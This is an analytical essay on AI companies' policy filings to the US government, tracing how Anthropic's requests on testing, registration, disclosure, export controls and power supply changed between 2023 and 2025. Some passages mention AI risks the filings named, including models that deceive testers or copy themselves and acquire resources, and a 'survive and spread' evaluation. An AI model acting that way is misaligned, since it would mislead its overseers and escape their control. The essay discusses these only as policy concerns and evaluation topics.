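| Microsoft | "Emerging threats" from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | More resources for NIST's work on measurement and standards | Risk-based rules for each sector, building on existing law | Not quoted | Not quoted |
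| Meta | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted | Requested | Not quoted |
| Frontier Model Forum | CBRN and advanced cyber threats | Voluntary government evaluations before and after release | None requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft is the hardest developer to classify. It told the White House that wide adoption of AI depended on trust in how it performs, and that "properly resourcing NIST" was vital to American leadership in measurement and standards. Both positions could support safety testing, but in the quoted passages Microsoft presented them as ways to increase AI use. The "emerging threats" it described came from hostile states, and it offered AI to defence and intelligence agencies to help counter them.

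Meta argued against restrictions on security grounds. It said that export controls on open model weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests", and it called the mix of state laws an "unworkable regulatory environment". Anthropic instead asked for export restrictions on some model weights. Each position suits the company's business, since Meta releases the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, while Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret.

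The last two columns of the table may show the clearest difference between Anthropic and its closest competitors. Anthropic did not ask to train on copyrighted works or to avoid state safety laws, both of which OpenAI and Google wanted. Its filing mentions state governments once, as partners in speeding up permits for energy and data centres, and mentions intellectual property as something that thieves or foreign governments might take.

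How much credit Anthropic deserves for this is debatable. Like its competitors, it trains on large amounts of text and would benefit if their arguments succeeded, so it gave up little by saying nothing. It was also silent on preemption rather than opposed to it, so a state legislator defending a bill like SB 1047 could not have cited its filing in support. Still, asking to remove safety rules would have undercut its suggestion that the government might one day need to impose them. By 2026 its position on testing was firmer. Reuters reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and that it proposed this in response to President Trump's call for a federal law to supersede state AI rules.

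### Whether the others had dropped the subject

The best evidence that competitors once had more risk content to drop concerns OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. Less than two years later, OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing and protection from state rules.

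Soon after the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic filings appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared them in a newsletter article, *AI Action Plan Responses*. The article noted that OpenAI had previously stressed the importance of AI safety in public but "entirely avoided the term" in its response. This is nearly correct, since the words "AI Safety" appear in OpenAI's filing only in the name of the institute that OpenAI suggested reimagining.

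Anthropic does no better on the same test, since it also used "safety" only in the names of institutes and a report. Lehane used the word somewhat more freely, for example when he asked the government to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad. The two companies therefore differ in content rather than vocabulary. Anthropic described test results for biological weapons and said when testing should become compulsory, while OpenAI did neither.

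The Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI was probably reacting to the administration's rejection of safety language. It also allowed that the filing might reflect OpenAI's private lobbying better than its earlier public statements did, in which case OpenAI had changed its public message but not its policy. The center's newsletter described all three filings as leaning into competition with China. It cautioned that all three were political documents, which the companies probably wrote with their audiences in mind, so Anthropic's defenders cannot hold this against OpenAI alone.

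The evidence that Google, Microsoft and Meta retreated is weaker. Their filings show what they emphasised in March 2025, but without comparable earlier filings it is impossible to tell how much they left out. In its remark about "disproportionate attention", Google welcomed a change that it saw "beginning to shift under the new Administration". This suggests relief at the new mood but does not prove that Google had once held a different view.

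### The joint filing from the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted a response to the White House on 14 March, the day after OpenAI and Google filed their own. In the *FMF Response* (2025), the Forum said that its work focused mainly on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, and argued that society could harness the benefits of AI only by managing "potential national security and public safety risks". Its first set of recommendations was titled "Supporting the science of AI security and safety", so the industry had not collectively abandoned the word "safety".

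The Forum asked the government to keep funding research on measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced models, to cooperate more closely with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and to support "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations" by government experts. It argued that the government has intelligence and expertise on CBRN weapons that companies lack, so companies cannot judge some of these risks well alone. It proposed testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which do nuclear-weapons work, and said greater testing capacity would also help officials understand how others could use foreign models. Anthropic had made much the same argument about foreign models eight days earlier.

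This weakens the claim that Anthropic was an exception in naming catastrophic dangers or in supporting government tests. Google could complain on Thursday about too much attention to risk, and an organisation it belongs to could ask on Friday for more research on the same risks. OpenAI and Google may have found it convenient to leave part of their risk content to the Forum, which has no products to sell and exists solely to manage these risks.

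Yet the joint filing is a modest commitment. An organisation set up to work on CBRN and cyber threats would naturally mention them, and membership does not prove that each company approved every sentence. Anthropic is a member, so the Forum's views are not wholly independent of its own. The Forum also did not ask for duties on developers, forecast when dangerous capabilities might arrive or report test results. The filing is a rough measure of what six competitors could support together: publicly stated concern about CBRN and cyber risks, better science and voluntary evaluations.

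Anthropic went further than that common position in four ways. It gave a date for powerful AI, reported worrying results from its own model, said the government should require testing if the evidence warranted it, and asked officials to encourage companies to disclose more about their testing and security. OpenAI's filing was vaguer about the dangers than the Forum's and also requested exemption from state safety laws. Google requested preemption too, but gave the research agenda more space than OpenAI did.

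Loss-of-control risk barely appears in these filings. Neither the Forum nor OpenAI mentioned it, so Anthropic went further than either with only half a sentence on control of agentic models.

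## The case that Anthropic's own filings narrowed

Anthropic was more outspoken than its competitors in March 2025, but they had asked for very little, so its own earlier requests are a more demanding comparison. In June 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that outside testing should be a condition of releasing advanced models, that developers should register their largest training runs with the government, and that a model above a risk threshold should stay off the market until it had adequate safeguards. The March 2025 filing contains none of these requests.

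Anthropic also described itself differently in the two filings. In 2023 it called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said its legal status as a public benefit corporation let it put its mission ahead of shareholder value. In 2025 it called itself "a leading frontier AI model developer" and one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country. These descriptions are partly advertising, and a company that had grown so much would naturally update them, but the dangers and duties described in the filings changed in much the same direction.

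### The dangers named

In 2023 Anthropic wrote mostly about what models might do on their own. It asked governments to help develop tests for "critical risks from advanced AI, such as deception and autonomy". Anthropic did not define these terms, but roughly, a deceptive model misleads the people who use or test it, and an autonomous one acts without human direction.

Anthropic did suggest tests for related abilities. To measure manipulation, testers could check whether a model significantly changed the beliefs of a varied group of people on some topic. To measure dangerous autonomous action, they could check whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money there, design weapons, or launch cyberattacks.

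Anthropic had been working on one such test since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The test was meant to find out whether Anthropic's language model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without help. ARC needed more than a customer's access to the model, because a model that fails at a task may succeed after fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of that task. Anthropic was therefore building a tool that would let ARC fine-tune the model without handling its weights. Anthropic reported that outside testers still relied heavily on the developer's staff, which was expensive and created a conflict of interest.

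| Danger | 2023 NTIA filing | March 2025 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by models | Named repeatedly as a critical risk | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named, with a proposed test | Not mentioned |
| Models copying themselves or acting alone | Named, with proposed tests and the "survive and spread" work | Half a sentence, on a study of "control over" highly agentic models |
| Biological weapons | Not mentioned, though weapons design in general is something to test for | Named, with test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 |
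| Cyberattacks | Something to test for | Named as an area of expected advances |
| Theft of model weights | Two-person controls on access; security rules for auditors | The main argument for eight security requests |
| Racing between developers or states | A harm that careless disclosure could speed up | Not named as a danger; Anthropic wanted to widen the American lead |

The critics' case rests mainly on the first three rows. Loss-of-control risk appears throughout the 2023 filing but is almost absent from the 2025 one. In 2023 Anthropic also asked for government grants for interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. It wanted the grants partly because this research might one day expose deception before a model's release. The 2025 filing has no such request, and the word "interpretable" appears in it only in the company's description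 of its own products.

Some dangers appear in both filings for different reasons. In 2023 Anthropic warned that bad actors might steal model weights and that giving auditors access would make leaks more likely. In 2025 it worried about theft mainly because stolen weights would undermine export controls.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners, also appear twice. Anthropic first proposed them, along with the European Union, as partners for harmonising safety standards. Two years later it wanted their help in monitoring what adversaries could do.

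### The duties requested

Anthropic's central proposal in 2023 was that researchers develop reliable tests, which would make it possible to set a risk threshold, and that the government then require every model to be evaluated against it. A developer whose model fell below the threshold would confirm that the model met existing safety standards and release it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt and regulators would review the case. Anthropic did not say who would set the threshold or order the halt.

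In the March 2025 filing, the duty to test comes last, after the government has found evidence of a critical risk. Anthropic did not say what a developer should do if its model failed the test.

| Duty on developers | 2023 NTIA filing | March 2025 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose evaluation methods and results | Mandatory in the near term, though not necessarily public | Government should "encourage" companies to share more |
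| Outside testing before release | Mandatory red teaming by outsiders, once good options exist | Voluntary agreements; developers must test only if there is evidence of critical risks |
| Register large training runs | Mandatory and confidential, from about 10^26 FLOP | Not mentioned |
| Halt deployment | Above a risk threshold, if safeguards fall short | Not mentioned |
| Meet security standards | Mandatory secure-software standards for frontier systems | NIST standards, with requirements for companies selling to the government |
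| Face liability | Possible penalties for failing to evaluate models or disclose risks | Not mentioned |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protections "could prove crucial" to compliance | Not mentioned |

In 2023, Anthropic proposed mandatory requirements in the first five rows of the table. By 2025 it proposed them in only two of those rows, and they would apply only if evidence emerged or a company wanted federal business.

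Registration would have applied before there was any evidence of danger. A developer would tell its home government the size and type of a planned model, the computing power involved and the expected completion date. It would also submit a safety plan, describe how it would monitor and stop the training run, and name the people responsible. Anthropic argued that new abilities tend to emerge in larger models and that regulators should know when to expect them.

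Anthropic also suggested that the government explore further ways to check developers' compliance with safety standards, including a registry of transfers and uses of advanced AI chips, remote or on-site monitoring, enforcement actions, and tracking the export of powerful models' weights. The 2025 filing also asks for government oversight of chips and weights, but to hold back foreign adversaries, including Chinese competitors, rather than to supervise developers such as Anthropic.

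### How firm the 2023 requests were

A fair comparison has to allow for the conditions in the 2023 filing, which did not demand immediate regulation. Anthropic wanted good outside red-teaming services to exist before the government made them compulsory, because most people with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. The risk threshold depended on tests that nobody had yet built. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP only a plausible bar "for now" and preferred rules based on what a model could do. It also opposed mandatory interpretability, fixed accountability standards and liability rules that put all the blame on developers.

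Anthropic softened the wording of one request within days. The heading in the filing is "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs", but Anthropic's public summary changed "Require" to "Establish". The text under the new heading still described a process for developers to report their runs, so the change may have been editorial.

Anthropic put different conditions on mandatory testing in 2023 and 2025, though a defender could argue that it was conditional in both years. In 2023, mandatory testing had to wait until good tests and testers were available. In 2025, it had to wait for evidence of a critical danger, which is often what the tests are meant to find.

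Government evaluations under voluntary agreements could supply some of that evidence, and Anthropic asked for more of them. They would work worst for a developer that refused to take part, since officials might learn little about its model until it was on sale. The 2023 proposal would have made participation mandatory.

### What the word counts show

Counting words gives a rougher comparison. The table counts nine terms in the full texts of both filings, which are about 7,600 words in 2023 and 4,200 in 2025. It counts word stems because the text extracted from the 2023 PDF runs many words together ("ifmisused", for example), so a search for whole words would miss some.

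| Stem | 2023 uses | 2023 per 1,000 words | 2025 uses | 2025 per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red team- | 21 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| adversar- | 6 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.9 |
| decept- | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| autonom- | 5 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| alignment | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| misuse | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| existential | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| catastroph- | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China, Chinese | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.4 |

Anthropic used no word beginning with "catastroph-" in either its 2023 filing or its March 2025 filing, so critics would be wrong to cite that row of the table as evidence of a retreat. "Misuse" is slightly more common in 2025, which fits the greater attention to weapons and theft.

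Several other rows need correcting because they count different senses of a word together. Four of the six uses of "adversar-" in 2023 concern adversarial testing, another name for red teaming, and one is in a question that NTIA wrote and Anthropic reprinted. Only one refers to hostile states, whereas all eight uses in 2025 do. The stem's frequency per thousand words more than doubled, but what Anthropic used it to discuss changed much more.

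The rate for "autonom-", by contrast, understates the change. It fell only from 0.7 to 0.5, but the 2023 uses all concern a danger, whereas both 2025 uses describe what powerful AI will be able to do, such as operating a mouse and keyboard. The drop in "alignment" is almost meaningless, because two of the three uses in 2023 are in the name of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the third concerns alignment with "public priorities". The single use of "existential" also describes ARC's work.

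Repetition inflates the figure for red teaming. Anthropic made that recommendation twice, in the summary and under a question, and the two versions account for seven of the 21 uses. The fall to zero also partly reflects a change in vocabulary, because the government evaluations that Anthropic requested in 2025 could well include red teaming.

Word counts also miss passages that use none of the chosen words. Anthropic could write about models uploading themselves to the internet, or about control over highly agentic models, without changing any of the counts. The counts are so small that one more use of a word in the 2025 filing would raise its rate by about 0.24. After these corrections, the solid findings are that deception disappeared from the text and that foreign adversaries, especially China, took up much more of it.

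### What critics said at the time

Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, appeared the day before the consultation closed. It described Anthropic's filing as "about what you'd expect", with an emphasis on risk and some steps to reduce it, "though nothing particularly stringent". It was much harsher on competitors, calling Google's filing "weaker" and the tone of OpenAI's "utterly shameless". The newsletter therefore supports both the view that Anthropic was an exception and the complaint that it asked for too little. The complaint is accurate because the filing contains no general and unconditional duty on developers.

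A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, was more disappointed. Replying to an automated copy of Anthropic's announcement, the reader objected that it was all about misuse and beating China and had "nothing about accident/systematic risks". The reader guessed that "testing for national security capabilities" was code for letting some alignment work continue, and did not think that was enough. The reader also compared AI to a car that needed seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit, since harm could come by accident and testing a finished product would not always prevent it.

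This is one forum comment, and "nothing" is a slight overstatement, because the filing does include the proposed study of agentic models. But the car comparison fits the proposals Anthropic had left out since 2023. Registering a training run and halting deployment above a threshold are like speed limits because they apply before anyone has been hurt. Most of what remained in 2025 would help officials learn about dangerous models or protect models from theft.

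### The commitments removed from the website

Around the time of the filing, Anthropic also deleted a reference to voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had sought and that Anthropic had made in July 2023 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. The companies had agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, to invest in cybersecurity, to share information about managing AI risks, and to research bias and discrimination.

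The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that these commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's "transparency hub", the part of its website that describes its safety practices. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported the finding and said the company seemed to have given no notice. Separate Biden-era commitments on AI-generated sexual imagery stayed up. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported co-founder Jack Clark's response that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. The article is dated 6 March 2025, the day Anthropic sent its filing to the White House.

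These reports connect the two events only by their timing. Anthropic hosts an archived copy of the older page, last updated on 19 November 2024, so readers can check what it removed. The page ends with a list of eight sets of commitments, and the White House's 2023 pledges are the fourth. The rest of the page describes Anthropic's practices on testing, security and information sharing, and links each one to related commitments such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, but never to the 2023 White House pledges. Deleting the pledges from the list would therefore have left the description of Anthropic's practices intact.

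This makes the deletion less serious than some headlines implied, but it still matters. The law does not enforce voluntary commitments, so companies are held to them largely by public visibility. Only a few months earlier, in its October 2024 essay *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic had said that its internal safety policy helped it keep the White House commitments. It had also argued that companies needed enforceable regulation because society would want reassurance that they were keeping their promises. Quietly removing one set of promises from a page about transparency is hard to reconcile with that argument.

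Clark's answer was about what the company would do, and later evidence is broadly consistent with it. On the hub in July 2026, Anthropic still described testing by outside organisations, information sharing with government bodies and research on discriminatory outputs, though this is the company's own account.

### Replies to the critics

The best answer to the critics is the change in how the filings cover biological weapons. The 2023 filing does not mention them, and its one reference to biology compares interpretability research to medical science. By 2025 Anthropic was reporting results from its own model and a competitor's. An official would learn much more from the later filing about how AI might contribute to a mass-casualty attack, even without the figures in the system card.

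The omission of a risk from Anthropic's 2023 filing is also a reason not to read too much into omissions in 2025. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that regulation had presented a dilemma in 2023 and 2024, when it was already clear to Anthropic that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons. If he remembers correctly, the company left a major worry out of its 21-page filing on AI accountability. It may also have still been worried about deception in 2025 without telling the White House. Another Anthropic text from 2025, a response to a draft report by California's working group on AI, provides direct evidence of this. In it, Anthropic wrote that its internal policy set out how it assessed models for "misuse and autonomy risks".

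This defence does more to show that Anthropic was sincere than to justify the filing, because the critics' claim is about what the company told the federal government, and officials cannot act on a worry that nobody mentions to them. The filings may differ partly because NTIA had asked about accountability and the White House about American dominance.

Defenders can also point out that the testing duty survived in principle. The sentence proposing it has a footnote citing the October 2024 essay, which makes a longer argument for binding rules and explicitly discusses catastrophic risk.

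In the essay, however, Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish safety policies and the results of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, whether or not the government had found a danger. In the filing, it only asked officials to "encourage" disclosure. The footnote shows that Anthropic had not disowned the essay, but it chose not to repeat the essay's stronger proposal in the filing.

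### Before or after the election

Anthropic's earlier policy statements suggest that Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 explains only part of the narrowing. In March 2024 the company still stressed testing by outsiders. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that a testing regime was the best way to avoid harm from AI, "whether deliberate or accidental".

Anthropic's requests had changed by August, when it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about California's SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2024). Legislators had by then adopted many of the amendments it wanted. In the letter, which Amodei signed, the company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. Anthropic supported requiring developers to adopt a written plan for managing catastrophic risk and to be honest about it. It also liked that the bill tied a company's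 liability for harm to the quality of its plan, because this gave developers a reason to write good plans.

Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement", or government action against a company before its model had hurt anyone. It worried about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders in advance and about a state agency's influence over compulsory audits. It also complained that the bill's whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

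This clearly contrasts with 2023, since halting the deployment of a model above a risk threshold is pre-harm enforcement, and Anthropic had then described whistleblower protections as potentially crucial. Anthropic argued in the letter that AI safety was too young a science for detailed rules. It said companies were better placed than most to discover what worked, so the law should reward good results and leave the methods to them. Prescriptive rules might make sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would otherwise have to obey the rules.

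The October essay continued this approach. Anthropic built the essay around its Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal framework from September 2023 that requires stronger safeguards for models that reach defined capability levels. This resembles the risk threshold in the NTIA filing, except that the company sets the levels and runs the tests. Anthropic wanted the law to make every frontier developer publish such a policy, with some way of verifying its claims. It did not ask for a register of training runs, mandatory outside red teaming or a government power to stop a release.

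The essay, however, called for more disclosure than the 2023 filing. Anthropic had earlier accepted that companies might show their test results only to the government, but now it wanted them published. It also urged governments to act within eighteen months, warning that the window for preventing harm was "closing fast". It said the states could act as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

The word "catastrophic" and its relatives follow the same pattern. They appear a dozen times in the August letter and nine times in the essay, but not in the March 2025 filing. The 2023 filing didn't use them either, so the change is a sharp drop only relative to what Anthropic was writing a few months earlier.

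The range of dangers discussed narrowed more gradually. The August letter concerns misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and does not discuss models acting on their own. In October Anthropic mentioned harm from "the accidental or autonomous behavior of the AI system itself", but most of its examples still involved misuse. Five months later, it covered such harm only in the half sentence on agentic models.

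The narrowing probably happened in two stages. By October 2024, before Trump won the election, Anthropic's main requests no longer included registration, compulsory outside testing or the power to halt a release. Between then and March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its request for mandatory publication of safety policies and test results, along with its explicit language about catastrophe. The new administration is a plausible cause of the second stage, but it cannot explain the first unless Anthropic was anticipating Trump's victory. The fight over SB 1047 and the company's growing confidence in its own policy are more likely explanations for the first stage.

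This timeline has weaknesses. A letter about one bill and an essay on the company's website need not list everything Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic said in the essay that it was not committed to any one approach. The timeline also omits Anthropic's comment of 2 February 2024, which NIST lists among those it received. That comment might show whether the company was still asking a federal agency for mandatory testing.

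Anthropic's forecasts changed differently from its accounts of dangers and duties. The 2023 filing gave no dates for dangerous capabilities. In August 2024 Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, and in October it said the world was "substantially closer" to such risks than a year before. In March 2025 it expected dramatic advances in sensitive fields within two to four years. The August forecast was about harm and the March one about capability, so the longer range does not show a postponement. The March filing's forecast for powerful AI itself was also nearer.

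Anthropic soon asked for binding rules again. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI developers, saying that AI progress would not "wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). Its published framework for complying with the law covers loss of control and sabotage by AI systems, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

According to *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), a summary by the business consultancy Digital Applied, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that third-party testing be compulsory for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the one it suggested in 2023 for registering training runs. The two thresholds would trigger different duties, so the lower figure does not by itself make the new proposal stricter. The proposal came just under two years after the letter to Newsom, close to the two to three years that Anthropic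 had said detailed rules might need.

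## Whether export controls and power supply count as risk policy

Nine of the 30 recommendations in the March 2025 filing concern chip exports or electric power. None would make a model safer or reveal what it can do, so they lower catastrophic risk only if an American lead in AI does. Readers who accept that a lead lowers the risk can conclude that Anthropic kept most of its risk content, while those who don't will see industrial policy in place of the earlier duties on developers. Anthropic's filings never set out the whole argument for that link, and Dario Amodei's essays supply only some of the missing steps.

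### The four export requests

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded by selling Chinese customers weaker versions that complied with the limits. In the March filing, Anthropic proposed four ways to tighten the controls. It also wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights", without saying which.

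The most consequential request concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at initial training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but it is very good at generating text. Developers need this for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts it to favour those that a scoring system rates highly. Generating these attempts takes a great deal of computing, so Anthropic regarded the H20's exemption from the controls as a loophole.

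In its July 2025 response to the Action Plan, Anthropic added a technical reason. How fast a chip generates text depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory. Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, had chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

Two other requests dealt with smuggling through third countries. Any country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would promise to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

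Anthropic also wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's limit on chip orders that needed no licence. The rule put close allies in Tier 1, with few restrictions, adversaries in Tier 3, with strict ones, and most other countries in Tier 2. A Tier 2 buyer could order fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the order would not count against the rule's caps. Someone supplying China could therefore place many orders just under the limit. Anthropic suggested that a four-member government committee choose the new limit and did not propose a number itself.

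The fourth request was more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Anthropic gave no amount.

### How much computing 1,700 chips provide

A rough calculation shows what the 1,700 limit could let through. Assume that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, close to its peak speed for training, and that a training run achieves 40% of that on average because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a single order would deliver:

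1,700 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

About 17 such orders would reach 10^26 FLOP, the size at which Anthropic proposed in 2023 that developers register training runs. They would contain nearly 29,000 chips and cost about $680 million. The buyer would need 23 orders if utilization were 30% and 14 if it were 50%. The buyer would also have to bring most of the chips together, since developers still train their largest models mainly within single data centres.

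The limit therefore matters for a run of that size, but much less for the "powerful AI" that Anthropic forecast. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. A million H100s would take 588 orders and cost about $23.5 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also wrote that he did not believe the controls were ever designed to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, the quantity in the example.

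By this reasoning, the H20 was a far bigger gap. In its April comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic put Chinese orders for the chip at 1.3 million, on top of a million shipped in 2024. The H20 is slower than the H100 for much of the work, but the 1.3 million ordered is still about 45 times the number of chips in the 17 orders.

### The Diffusion Rule comment and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic sent its comment to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025. By then the administration had restricted the H20, a decision it would reverse that summer. Anthropic asked the department to keep the Diffusion Rule, start it on 15 May as planned and leave it in force during any revision, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips. It repeated its requests on smuggling and enforcement, but also proposed loosening the rule for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres, which could get more chips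 by signing an agreement. They would also have to prevent China from using their chips remotely.

The comment contains much more evidence than the March filing. Anthropic cited an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI found that American developers had increased the computing power used in training about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers about threefold. If those rates continued for three years, the gap would grow by a factor of nearly five. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. He said Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, or up to four times counting their less efficient use of data. In its public summary, Anthropic attributed the whole range, "2-4x", to chip restrictions.

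The comment's one paragraph about catastrophic misuse links the chips to weapons more directly than anything in the March submission to the White House. Anthropic warned that models were approaching expert knowledge in some areas of biology and that the United States had to keep the technology out of "the wrong hands". It mentioned the biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet again and added a footnote acknowledging that the model still made critical errors and could give only limited help, a caveat missing from the March submission. Nearly everything else in the comment concerns Chinese competition, smuggling and the location of data centres.

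Nvidia objected within days. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the chipmaker ridiculed two of Anthropic's examples, in which smugglers hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed chips with live lobsters. A spokesperson accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that smuggling was well documented.

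Anthropic and Nvidia each had a point. Anthropic's footnote for the pregnancy story cites an article about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, ordinary computer chips that nobody would use to train a frontier model. Another example involves 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. But the lobster article was about Nvidia's own graphics chips, and Anthropic's comment also mentions an alleged $390 million scheme in Singapore to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia did not address that case in the statement Nolan quoted. Nvidia also had a large stake in the outcome. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told members of Congress that the rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world, as it had from China.

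Others doubted that the rule would protect the American lead. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that it would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing systems without them. Oracle, which sells cloud computing abroad, called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last Relegating US National Security to Leading from Behind* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said the rule had replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries with a sweeping framework that determined who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them. If Brookings is right, controls on China could work while controls on other countries weakened the American lead, so a person could reasonably support Anthropic's position on the H20 and reject its position on the Diffusion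 Rule.

### The power request

Anthropic told the White House that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, more than the largest American nuclear plants produce. Because several companies would train such models and also need power to run them for customers, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. Its five recommendations concerned faster federal permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, cooperation with states, federal funding and the use of federal land.

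Anthropic linked power supply to risk in the paragraph after its recommendations. It warned that if power ran short, American developers might move abroad, and that some authoritarian governments were already trying to attract them with cheap energy. A developer that trains a model in a foreign data centre has to keep the weights there, at least for a time. The host government or someone inside the building might copy them, or the government could threaten to cut off the power to get what it wanted. Anthropic also feared that companies might build AI systems abroad "without proper security protocols".

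This is a sensible security argument, but it supports a narrower policy than the one Anthropic requested. Permits and power lines would make it easier for companies to stay in the United States, but the energy section wouldn't stop them from leaving for a better offer. The Diffusion Rule would have done more, since it required companies to keep much of their computing in the United States and capped what they could build elsewhere.

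Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) expanded on the energy recommendations in about 30 pages. Anthropic wanted the government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centres, shorten environmental reviews and use federal powers to get around slow state approvals of power lines. As a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise orders needed for national defence, to make electric utilities connect AI training centres. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, so 50 gigawatts for AI alone would exceed all the capacity the United States added that year.

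The dates in Anthropic's power forecasts changed between documents. In March it expected a five-gigawatt training run by 2027. In July it expected two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, and moved the 50-gigawatt figure to 2028. The April comment cites a McKinsey projection that AI would need 50 additional gigawatts by 2030. These figures describe slightly different things, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that estimates varied widely. Still, an official who relied on the March numbers would have planned for the largest training runs a year earlier than the July forecast.

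The main text of the July report contains no passage on catastrophic risk and never mentions model weights. Anthropic justified the buildout on grounds of national security, jobs and economic growth, and justified using the Defense Production Act by the need to preserve democratic countries' military advantages. The report is Anthropic's longest treatment of power supply, but it omits the security argument that had connected power supply to risk in March. Anthropic repeated that argument in a single sentence of its response to the Action Plan, two days after publishing the report.

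Ten days after Anthropic published its report, Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to the administration. They asked it to keep incentives for companies to build in the United States in whatever replaced the Diffusion Rule. Their letter opened with American workers, security and prosperity.

### From an American lead to lower catastrophic risk

The full argument for treating these requests as risk policy has six premises:

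1. Powerful AI could arrive by 2027 and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic wrote this in both filings.
2. More computing power produces more capable models. The April comment makes this case at length, citing the scaling laws.
3. Chip controls and domestic construction would keep China behind. This is the main claim of both filings.
4. The world is safer if democracies build powerful AI before autocracies do. In the filings Anthropic mostly took this for granted. Amodei defended it in his essays.
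5. A lead gives developers time to make their models safer. This appears only in Amodei's essays.
6. The developers in the lead would use the time that way. Neither the filings nor the essays establish this.

In April, Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". In January, Amodei had explained why he feared a world in which both the United States and China had powerful AI. He thought that even if their systems were equally good, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. If China could not get millions of chips, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He said the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

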